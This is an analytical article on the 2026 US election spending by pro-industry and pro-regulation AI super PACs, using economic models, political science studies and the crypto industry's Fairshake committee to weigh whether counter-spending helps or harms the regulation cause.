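# Counter-PACs in AI policy: whether answering industry election money with pro-regulation money helps or harms

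## The two groups of political committees and the laws they fight over

A counter-PAC is a political committee, or a group of them, that donors form to offset an opposing interest's election spending. In the 2026 US elections, that interest was a wealthy part of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Investors and executives who want light rules for AI launched a network of committees called Leading the Future in August 2025. A few months later, people who want stronger rules formed their own network, Public First, in response. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million in spending by AI committees across 68 House and Senate seats.

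The donors behind the second network hoped to move policy their way, or at least to stop the first network from moving it the other way. It isn't clear that they did either, and the money could have hurt their cause. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that some Democrats think one pro-regulation group's attacks on fellow Democrats could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

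### What the law lets each kind of group do

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate with one. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), corporations and very rich people have been a major and growing source of election money since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, and most of that money goes through super PACs and nonprofits.

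Super PACs make independent expenditures, which are spending for or against a candidate without the candidate's consent or cooperation. They report this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), often within a day or two. For example, the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from Jobs and Democracy PAC, a pro-regulation committee, shows that on 22 April 2026 the committee paid a consulting firm $18,000 to produce an advertisement for Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio, and $57,720 to run it online.

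Poindexter could not legally have ordered the advertisement or approved its script, and he could not have returned the money, because it never passed through his campaign. A candidate can only welcome such help or disown it. When Leading the Future endorsed several House Democrats in the spring of 2026, the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) urged them to disavow the endorsement. The committee could have kept spending for them even if they had all done so.

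The other vehicle is the 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may do some election work and need not publish its donors. Tax rules forbid it to make campaigning its primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that, in practice, people usually take this to mean that campaigning must make up less than half of its spending. A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which must then disclose the nonprofit as its donor but not the people who funded the nonprofit. Critics call this dark money. Both AI networks include a 501(c)(4).

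### Leading the Future

Four people supplied nearly all the money in Leading the Future's filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. These dates and sums come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a money-tracking project. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* has the same totals. Curi reports that Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but pulled out, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

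The lead committee collects the money and passes it to the network's other committees. Think Big spends on Democrats and American Mission on Republicans, so that the network has allies in both parties. The network copied this design from the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake committee. According to Transformer's *Think Big* page, $24.5 million of the $25 million that Think Big had raised by mid-October came from the lead committee. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the lead committee gave Think Big and American Mission $10 million each in the second quarter. Building the Future, a late addition, campaigns for data centres. It spent everything, about $2.5 million, on one Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Transformer. The network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, runs issue campaigns. Birnbaum (2026) reports that Campaign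 Legal Center has also complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission hide where their spending ends up.

The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say this is necessary for economic security and the race with China. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, they said they judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and protects users, so on paper they do not oppose all regulation.

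### Public First and the smaller committees

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the head of the rival network. It says it wants safety standards and transparency rules, and wants states to stay free to write their own, according to Sludge (2026). Its three super PACs mirror the other side's: Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and a bipartisan committee called Public First PAC raises money and hands it on. (The polling firm called Public First has no connection with any of them.)

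Public First PAC's named donors mostly work in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and five of his colleagues together gave about $2.2 million. Transformer also lists $250,000 from an employee of Google DeepMind and $5,000 from one at OpenAI. Amodei's gift was personal, like the Brockmans', and the committee can spend it on campaigns for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes.

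These gifts are a small part of the total. The receipts listed on Transformer's pages for Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values PAC and Public First PAC come to roughly $29.7 million by the end of September, excluding transfers among the three. At least $24.3 million of that came from Public First Action, which does not publish its donors, so nobody outside the organization can say who paid for most of the pro-regulation advertising. The counter-PACs' opponents are more transparent, since anyone can look up who gave Leading the Future's super PACs their $75 million.

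Several smaller committees joined the pro-regulation side.

- Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with money from tech employees, labour unions and parents. Its founders are the Democratic organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) put its funds at about $5 million, with a goal of $15 million.
- Dream NYC supported Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress. Its largest donor was Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, who gave $290,000 by the end of March, as Transformer shows, and another $500,000 in May, according to the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). An OpenAI employee added $200,000.
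- You Can Push Back also supported Bores. Chris Larsen, the executive chairman of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave it $3.5 million in April 2026, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*.

### What Anthropic gave, and on what terms

Press reports conflict about Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, and some of the early ones were wrong. The company announced the $20 million gift on 12 February 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) both said that the money would back candidates. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote of public education and promoting safeguards, and mentioned no restriction on election use.

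In April a spokesperson told Transformer that Anthropic had barred the use of its first $20 million donation to influence federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. On 21 July it announced a second $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. Anthropic's July statement (2026) said that neither gift could go towards influencing the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office, whereas the April wording had covered only federal elections. The difference could matter, since Reuters had named a candidate for governor of Tennessee, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, among those the group was backing.

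The condition restricts less than it seems to. Money that can only pay for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. It also gives the nonprofit more room under the tax rules: if campaigning must stay below half of all spending, then $40 million of education work allows nearly $40 million of election work paid for by someone else. And the line between the two is thin. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and told viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer points out that this may not count as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. (Gottheimer was also among the Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed.)

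### Money claimed, received and spent

Both sides announce totals far larger than their super PACs' filings support. The table lists separately the groups' own claims, their committees' reported receipts, and their independent expenditures. All dates are in 2026. Committees pass money to one another, so the receipts column counts some dollars twice and adding it up would overstate the total.

| Committee | The group's own claim or goal | Reported receipts | Independent expenditures | Source |
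|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lead committee) | Over $140M for the whole network (April) | $75.5M (31 March) | None (4 June) | Axios, Transformer |
| Think Big | – | $25.0M (14 October) | $18.8M (1 December) | Transformer |
| American Mission | – | At least $20M (30 June) | $16.3M (cycle total) | Axios, Transformer, Citation Needed |
| Building the Future | – | None (30 September) | $2.5M (1 December) | Transformer |
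| Public First Action (nonprofit) | Over $80M (before Anthropic's July gift) | Not published | – | Axios |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | – | $20.7M (30 September) | $18.5M (1 December) | Transformer |
| Defending Our Values PAC | – | $8.4M (30 September) | $7.9M (1 December) | Transformer |
| Public First PAC | – | $4.9M (30 September) | None (2 December) | Transformer |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7M with its nonprofit (October) | – | – | Curi |
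| Dream NYC | – | $1.2M this year (3 June) | $0.9M (3 June) | FEC |
| You Can Push Back | – | $3.5M from Larsen (April) | $1.9M (4 June) | Follow the Crypto, Transformer |

Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, and its super PACs' filings show a little over half of that from outside donors. Some of the rest may be held by Build American AI, which publishes nothing, and some may have been pledges. Public First Action's figure, from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, is just as hard to check. Spending is easier to verify. Leading the Future's committees made about $37.6 million in independent expenditures and Public First's made about $26.4 million, a ratio of roughly three to two. Spending by smaller pro-regulation committees narrows the gap further.

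### Preemption and the RAISE Act

Preemption happens when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can bar states from adding anything, even where Congress has written few rules of its own. Public First worries about the last case. When Anthropic made its first gift, it said that no federal framework for AI was on the horizon, and overriding state laws at that point would leave developers with few duties specific to AI. Both networks say they want national rules, but Leading the Future wants one light rulebook in place of state laws, while Public First Action would accept preemption only if Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

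The state law at the centre of the 2026 fight is New York's RAISE Act, which places safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. Bores (2026), who co-wrote it, says it requires major developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse of their systems. He has called it the strongest AI safety law in the country, and Common Dreams reports that he has also called it "light-touch" regulation. Both can be true, since there was little to compare it with. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have gone beyond disclosure and reporting. Anthropic, which has since supported regulation, objected to that bill's "pre-harm enforcement", meaning action against a developer before any harm has occurred.

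### What would count as helping

Races won are a poor measure of whether the counter-PACs helped. A candidate can take their support, win, and then vote for preemption. A candidate can also lose to a rival who has adopted the same position on AI. The donors' stated aims make a better yardstick, and Anthropic's February announcement lists the ones it shares with Public First Action:

- transparency duties for companies that build the most powerful models;
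- a federal framework, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals;
- targeted rules on the nearest dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The first three aims are the easiest to check against bills and votes. The money helped if law and policy ended up closer to these aims than they would have been without it, and harmed if they ended up further away. By July Anthropic was asking for more, including independent evaluation of models and government power to block dangerous ones, but the most expensive primaries were already over, so the February list is a fairer test of what the money was for.

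The donors' opponents think that meeting these aims would be bad for the country. An early advertisement against Bores, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". That worry is reasonable if states write conflicting rules, because a model released in one state is in effect released in all of them. It applies less to laws like the RAISE Act, which require a few large companies to publish documents and report incidents, because a company could do this once for several states. Leading the Future's leaders add that delay helps China. Anthropic instead sees the rivalry with China as a reason for tighter controls on chips; critics usually reply that such controls cost American firms sales and push China to build its own chips. Some critics also suspect that Anthropic favours rules that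 would suit its own business, but the company says the rules would bring it more scrutiny.

Leading the Future also objects on tactical grounds. It told Curi that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about safety should therefore be building a broad coalition.

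## How campaign money can change a law, and what counter-spending can undo

Campaign money can change a law in four ways. Donors can change who wins a seat. They can influence what sitting legislators propose or vote for by threatening to spend against them, even if they never spend the money. They can buy access to the people who write bills. And they can get Congress to take up an issue or ignore it. Equal spending by the other side roughly cancels the effect on elections and the threats, but not the access or the influence over what Congress takes up.

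### Changing who wins

Economists often model an election as a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If candidate A has $3 million behind her and candidate B has $1 million, A wins with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Suppose an industry group now spends $4 million for B. A's chance falls to 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%. If a counter-PAC answers with $4 million for A, her chance recovers to 7/12, about 58%. The equal sum restores a little over half of what she lost, and restoring all of it would take $12 million. But if A had started with $1 million against B's $3 million, the same spending on both sides would have raised her chance from 25% to about 42%. Large equal sums move any race towards even odds, which helps the candidate who started with less money at the expense of the one who started with more.

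In the same model, both sides can spend a lot without changing either side's chance of winning. If we ignore the candidates' own money and assume that winning is worth V dollars to each side, a side that spends x against an opponent's y expects to gain V·x/(x + y) − x. It does best by choosing x = √(Vy) − y. When both sides do this, each spends V/4, and neither can gain by cutting back alone. Each wins half the time, as it would if both had spent a tenth as much, and together they have spent half of what winning is worth.

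Counter-spending draws more money out of an opponent up to a point, and beyond that it leads the opponent to spend less. With V at $40 million, a side's best reply to $1 million of opposing spending is $5.3 million. The best reply rises to $10 million when the other side spends $10 million, then falls to $8.3 million when the other side spends $20 million.

Real voters respond to spending far more weakly than this. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine studies of their own, run with a canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016. Their best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.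 The nine new studies found an average effect of zero for contact in that period. Contact many months before the election did persuade people, but the effect faded before they voted.

However, Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and ballot measures. They attribute the difference to party labels. Most voters in a general election follow the party label whatever else they hear, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party.

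They had less evidence on television advertising. Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw have since studied it in more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. Their strictest test compared neighbouring counties in the same state that see different advertisements because they are in different television markets. Airing 100 more advertisements than the opponent gained a candidate about 0.02 percentage points of the vote in a presidential race and 0.08 or 0.09 points in a House race. They estimated that a vote in a Senate race costs about $200, so a $2 million advantage would bring in some 10,000 votes. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can matter in a close race.

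This matters for the AI committees because they spent so much on primaries. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future had put more than $24 million into primary races by the end of June. By then, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had theirs. That record is weak evidence that the money worked. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, points out in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that AI committees mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

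Campaign spending has little effect in most general elections, so an equal opposing sum would have little to undo. In a primary the effect may be large, and an equal number of equally good advertisements should undo most of it, because the effect in the television study came from one side's advantage over the other. The reply also has to come in time. If a counter-PAC learns of an attack from a filing the next day and needs a week to get its own advertisement on air, the attack goes unanswered in the meantime.

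### Deterring sitting legislators

A threat can work without costing anything. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model a race between two candidates and one interest group that wants a policy voters mildly dislike. In the simplest version of their model, the deciding voter picks A when

b + ε − τA + τB + mA − mB > 0.

Here b is the voters' existing lean towards A, and ε is luck. Each τ is a candidate's support for the group's policy, measured by how much it hurts her with voters. Each m is the money the group spends for her, up to M per candidate.

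1. The group tells each candidate that if she refuses to support its policy, it will spend M on her opponent.
2. If A refuses, she loses M from the sum above. If she gives in, she loses only τA. So she is willing to support the policy up to the point where τA equals M.
3. B faces the same choice and reaches the same answer.
4. Both candidates support the policy, neither has gained on the other, and the group keeps its money.

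That is the outcome in a close race. In a lopsided one, the group does better to focus on the likely winner, promising her M if she cooperates and threatening to give her opponent M if she doesn't. Refusing would then shift the balance of money against her by 2M, so the group gets 2M worth of support for a payment of M. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a group pays the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000, which gets as much from her as a $12,000 gift with no threat.

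Their evidence is indirect. In House elections from 1984 to 1990, committees that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest races, only 7.4% of their money went to opposing candidates in matching amounts, whereas older models imply that all of it should. They also gave more to safe winners than to candidates in close races. These patterns are consistent with groups buying support partly with threats, but nobody observed the threats. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) set out the competing view in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that donors give little because they get little in return.

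The sugar industry shows why the choice between these explanations matters. It gave $2.8 million in the 1998 election cycle, while the federal sugar programme was worth about $1 billion to it in 1998 alone. Chamon and Kaplan count 11 sugar committees with at least $10,000 in reserve. If each had threatened to spend $10,000 against every House winner, the threats would have totalled $48 million, 40 times what the industry's committees gave in House races.

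Those committees faced legal limits on gifts to candidates. Chamon and Kaplan expect interest groups to gain influence now that super PACs can spend without limit, even if large groups end up spending less. A group can also use the same reserve to threaten many people at once, since it has to punish only the few who defy it. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, Axios reported, and any legislator considering an AI bill could look that up.

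Chamon and Kaplan leave out rival groups, but the simple version of their model can easily include one. Suppose a counter-PAC promises to spend C on any candidate whom the industry group punishes. Refusing the industry group now costs her M − C, which is also the most support the group can extract from her. If C equals M, the threat gains the group nothing. If everyone believes both the threat and the promise, neither group spends anything. A counter-PAC could therefore succeed while reporting very little spending. It could also spend heavily and fail if the money goes to races where no legislator was wavering.

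An example with invented numbers shows how much a legislator's decision can depend on what she believes. A House member has a 90% chance of re-election and would accept a drop of up to 4 percentage points to sponsor an AI safety bill. An industry committee has hinted that it will spend $5 million against any sponsor. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will follow through, and that the attack would lower her chance of re-election by 12 points. A counter-PAC then promises her $5 million if the attack comes, which would win back 8 of the 12 points if the money arrived.

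| Invented case | Chance of attack | Points an attack would cost her | Expected loss | Gain from sponsoring | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is alone | 50% | 12 | 6.0 | 4 | −2.0 |
| Promised support, which she thinks 80% likely to arrive | 50% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 4 | +1.2 |
| Promised support, which she thinks 30% likely to arrive | 50% | 9.6 | 4.8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Promised support, 80% likely, but it provokes the industry | 80% | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

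She drops the bill if she is on her own, which means the industry committee has changed policy without spending anything, but she sponsors it if she can rely on support. She has to believe the promise of support is at least 50% likely to be kept, so a counter-PAC that has never defended anyone may need to spend money on a defense once or twice before she trusts it. The last row shows the risk of escalation. If the counter-PAC's involvement raises the chance of an attack above about 71%, she is better off dropping the bill despite the help.

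Kovacevich thinks both networks are mainly after this kind of effect. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wants politicians to know it will target them if they push regulation without the industry's input, while Public First Action wants them to know it will support them. The campaign against Alex Bores fits his description. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the final RAISE Act, which New York's governor had weakened before signing, yet it spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Beating him could not change a law already on the books, so any effect on policy had to come mostly through other legislators who were thinking of writing one.

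### Buying access

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the one good experiment on whether donors get better access. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The emails were identical except that a random third described these members as donors and the rest described them as constituents.

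The member of Congress or the chief of staff met 12.5% of the groups that CREDO had described as donors (eight offices out of 64) and 2.4% of the others (three out of 127). These are few meetings, but chance would rarely produce such a difference. Donors did not get more meetings overall (52% against 57%), but they met more senior people. The experiment can't show whether access changes laws, because only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. Nobody told the offices that the visitors had funded a super PAC either, though a legislator has more reason to notice a million dollars of advertising than the word "donors" in an email.

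When both sides meet with a legislator, the result depends on what each presents. *Counteractive Lobbying* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1994) tries to explain why groups spend much of their time lobbying legislators who already agree with them. A legislator might, for example, lean towards an AI bill but be unsure what it would do.

1. A group that opposes the bill has a reason to lobby her, since it may know something that would change her mind.
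2. A group that supports the bill has no reason to visit as long as she hears from nobody else. She is already on its side.
3. Once the supporters expect the opponents to visit, they have to visit too, or risk losing her.

On this view, groups lobby friendly legislators to counter their opponents' lobbying. Austen-Smith and Wright tested the idea on the 1987 Senate fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Later scholars have used it much more widely. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court*, for example, applies it to groups that lobby the justices to negate their opponents' efforts.

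Equal advertising by two sides cancels out, but equal lobbying can give a legislator useful facts from both. If she can check what each group tells her, she may well decide better than if neither had come. This is the most attractive thing that counter-money could do in Washington, and it doesn't need a super PAC. But a legislator's time is limited, and if donors on both sides of an issue fill it, people who have never given to a campaign are no better off than before.

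Matching an industry's election spending wouldn't secure the same access. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists other channels that large companies use, including charitable giving, political connections and the mobilisation of employees. Anthropic has several of these too, so the donors behind both networks may have better access than their committees' filings suggest.

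### Raising or burying an issue

Most bills die because legislators never get to them. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported abolition, the public liked it, and no organised group opposed it. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities. The measure was attached at the last minute to a spending bill, which was vetoed for an unrelated reason. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue was gone.

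AI has a similar problem with voters. In a March poll that Rogelberg cites, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, even though it had risen further than any other issue. A candidate can disagree with most voters about AI and lose very few of them. An industry that wants light rules therefore has good reason to pay for advertisements about other issues instead of arguing about AI in public.

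Public First Action tried to raise the issue of AI regulation. Its first advertisements, The Spokesman-Review reported, praised two Republicans: Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Pete Ricketts for supporting export controls on AI chips. If the industry had spent an equal sum on advertisements attacking AI regulation, viewers would have heard about the subject twice as often, which would have helped the side that wanted attention for it. Spending that money on advertisements about crime or taxes instead might have drawn attention away from AI.

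It's hard to say how much of the attention AI has received since then is due to campaign money. Public First Action's Brad Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them. But Anthropic had recently released models powerful enough to alarm legislators, which could explain much of the increase even without advertising.

### Does the richer side win?

Leech and colleagues studied the whole process across 98 randomly chosen federal policy issues, drawing on more than 300 interviews and information on over 1,200 organisations. On issues with two or more opposing sides, the side with more resources got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on whether they measured lobbying budgets, campaign contributions or something else. The same team's book, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), reports that 60% of lobbying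 campaigns failed to change policy at all.

A result like this could mean that money does very little, in which case a counter-PAC is a waste. It could also mean that money does a lot, but each side raises more when it expects the other to spend, so the effects cancel. In that case, a side that stopped spending would start to lose. Leech and colleagues lean partly towards the second reading, since they found that groups mobilise when their opponents do. A correlation between resources and results can't show which reading is right. Kalla and Broockman's persuasion experiments can, for their narrower question, because an opposing campaign couldn't tell which voters had been contacted and so couldn't target a reply at them. In their general-election experiments, the money did very little.

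Businesses got their way slightly more often than other groups. Of all the resources of a whole side, only the number of allies in the middle ranks of government was associated with success. Frank Baumgartner told the university magazine Endeavors, "It's not that money doesn't matter", because he thinks the political system already favours the wealthy. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on the two sides can cancel out while a few established groups at the top still get what they want.

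If equal spending on both sides tends to leave the law unchanged, its value to counter-PAC donors depends on what the law is now. States are free to regulate AI unless Congress stops them, so the donors get what they want on preemption if Congress does nothing, but they don't achieve their other aims, such as a federal framework with transparency duties. Matching the industry dollar for dollar is therefore a much better plan for blocking a bill than for passing one.

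### The case for and against answering

The best argument for a counter-PAC is that somebody has to counter the industry's threats against legislators who sponsor AI bills. Those threats cost the industry almost nothing if nobody contests them, and public opinion won't protect the sponsors while AI ranks 29th among voters' concerns. The argument holds even if advertising wins few elections, as long as legislators believe it wins many. It favours defending legislators who have taken a risk, but gives little support to helping friendly incumbents in safe seats.

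One objection to counter-spending is that it makes AI safety a partisan cause. The Public First network began with advertisements for Republicans, but its Democratic committee made about 70% of its independent expenditures, partly because of one expensive primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's committees split theirs almost evenly. If Republicans come to see safety money as mostly Democratic money, the donors could lose votes that they need in the Senate. Voters might also become harder to persuade. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion about candidates mostly fails once a party label is available, and the same might be true of AI policies. Extending the finding from candidates to policies is a guess, but donors who want a law that outlasts one Congress should take the possibility seriously.

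The money could instead pay for lobbyists, policy research, help with drafting bills, or technical work on making AI safe. Leech and colleagues' finding about mid-level allies supports such spending, since much ordinary lobbying consists of doing research and counting votes for officials who already agree. US donors can also deduct gifts to a charity that stays out of elections, but not gifts to a super PAC. Anthropic's $40 million, the largest known gift on the pro-regulation side, is on paper already restricted to uses other than influencing elections. The objection is that research and draft bills are of little use if no legislator dares to introduce a bill. The strength of this objection depends on how many legislators the threat of industry election spending actually frightens, which nobody has measured.

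### Who provoked whom

The remaining objection is that counter-spending prompts more industry spending, so its donors end up facing a stronger opponent than they started with. The dates offer a partial test of this.

| Date | Leading the Future | Public First network and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Launches; Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans give $50M | – |
| November 2025 | – | Carson and Stewart found Public First Action |
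| End of 2025 | Claims $125M | – |
| February 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz give another $25M | Anthropic announces its first $20M |
| April 2026 | Claims over $140M | – |
| June 2026 | – | Public First Action claims $80M |
| July 2026 | – | Anthropic announces its second $20M |

Leading the Future launched about three months before Public First Action existed, so the counter-PAC did not provoke its launch. There is also little sign that it provoked a large increase afterwards. Leading the Future's claimed total grew by roughly $15 million between the end of 2025 and April, while Public First Action's went from nothing to $80 million in about eight months. The $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave in February was probably part of an existing plan rather than a reply to Anthropic. They had given the same amount in August, and Bloomberg reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement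 that Leading the Future already planned to spend $125 million. Greg Brockman later cancelled a further gift. On the public record, most of the escalation after November 2025 came from the pro-regulation side, though the industry's donors may have privately pledged more than the filings show.

Kovacevich makes a different claim, which these dates can't refute. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's efforts to pass AI laws. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he doubted any of this would "necessarily" have happened. Anthropic's advocacy did come first. In 2024 it gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, and in June 2025 Amodei argued publicly against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

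But other explanations fit the timing at least as well. The Senate killed the moratorium, with opposition from both parties, shortly before Leading the Future launched (Fortune, 2025). After that, anyone who wanted a single national rulebook needed a friendlier Congress, whatever Anthropic did. Andreessen Horowitz had also just been among the largest donors to the crypto industry's Fairshake, so it had a method and a reason to think it worked. And Anthropic had been fairly cautious about supporting state laws before the launch. It endorsed California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of advanced models, only in September 2025, after the launch.

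Even if Kovacevich is right, his claim is an objection to seeking AI laws, and only indirectly to counter-PACs. To avoid provoking the industry, donors who want those laws would have had to give up on them or leave the work to people the industry found less threatening. Leading the Future already had more than $100 million in cash and commitments by the time these donors were deciding whether to fund a counter-PAC.

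## The crypto industry's Fairshake committee, 2024 and 2026

Leading the Future copied the design of Fairshake, and one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also Fairshake's spokesman. Fairshake's record over two national elections gives some idea of what an industry can get by spending heavily when no committee of similar size opposes it. In 2024 the Fairshake network spent $131 million on 71 congressional races, according to Duong (2026), a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group critical of the crypto industry. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted. In 2026 crypto committees spent more, but they lost their most expensive race and failed to get a second law.

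### Did anyone oppose it?

No committee similar in size to Fairshake seems to have formed to oppose crypto in either election. Such a committee would have needed a great deal of money. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes journalist Charles Duhigg, who found that crypto companies supplied almost half of all corporate donations to political committees in the 2024 cycle.

But the candidates the industry opposed had other help. In a general election, party committees defend their candidate whatever the attacker's motive. The 2026 Senate race in Ohio was among the most expensive in the chamber's history, according to Lang and Price (2026), *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, and crypto paid for only part of it. The industry had no rival in election spending on crypto policy, but in Congress it faced lobbyists for banks, which compete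 with some crypto companies for customers' money.

### How Fairshake works

Fairshake raises its money early and publicizes the total. It started 2026 with $193 million (The Texas Tribune, 2026), about a third of it left over from 2024. Most of the rest came from three companies: the exchange Coinbase ($56 million), Ripple ($48 million) and Andreessen Horowitz ($24 million) (White, 2026, *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*). In mid-May, Fairshake had still not announced its targets for the autumn. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) describes Republicans as furious about this, because they had promoted the industry's bills and wanted help. The delay may have helped Fairshake, though, by keeping more legislators worried.

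Fairshake attacks only a few critics. In early 2024 it helped defeat Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, then hinted that it might do the same in Maryland. *Why Are Any Democrats Supporting a Bill* (2026), an opinion piece by Fletcher Calcagno in Talking Points Memo, describes what happened next. Within days, the Democratic candidate Angela Alsobrooks had filled in a questionnaire from Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase backs. She said she had never traded crypto and agreed with all the group's talking points. Once in the Senate, she cosponsored the industry's main bill. Calcagno is a critic of the industry, and Alsobrooks may have wanted its money more than she feared its attacks. Still, few cases show a candidate's position moving so soon after a threat.

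Most of the candidates Fairshake helps are ones it likes, and they come from both parties. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, supports Republicans, and another, Protect Progress, supports Democrats. In 2024 the network spent about $10 million each on two Democrats running for the Senate, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. Slotkin's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had dropped his hostility to crypto by then, and complained about "the price to go from an 'F' to an 'A'" on Stand With Crypto's scorecard. Helping Democrats makes sense for an industry that needs 60 votes in the Senate, but Fairshake lost some donors over it. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024. This cycle they gave it nothing and put more than $21 million into a committee for Trump's supporters.

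Fairshake's advertisements seldom mention crypto. Those for Gallego promoted his military service and his support for border enforcement. Brown (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that crypto and AI committees promised Democratic voters in Illinois in 2026 that their candidates would fight Trump. The advertisements avoid crypto because few voters prioritize it and many distrust it. In a poll commissioned by the trade publication CoinDesk, 1% of voters called crypto their top priority, and many associated it with scammers. When a candidate wins after advertisements about border enforcement, the result isn't evidence of what voters think of crypto.

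### Ohio in 2024

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of crypto's most prominent critics. Fairshake announced in March 2024 that it would target him, and spent more than $40 million to elect his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Brown lost. Fairshake said he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts", and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

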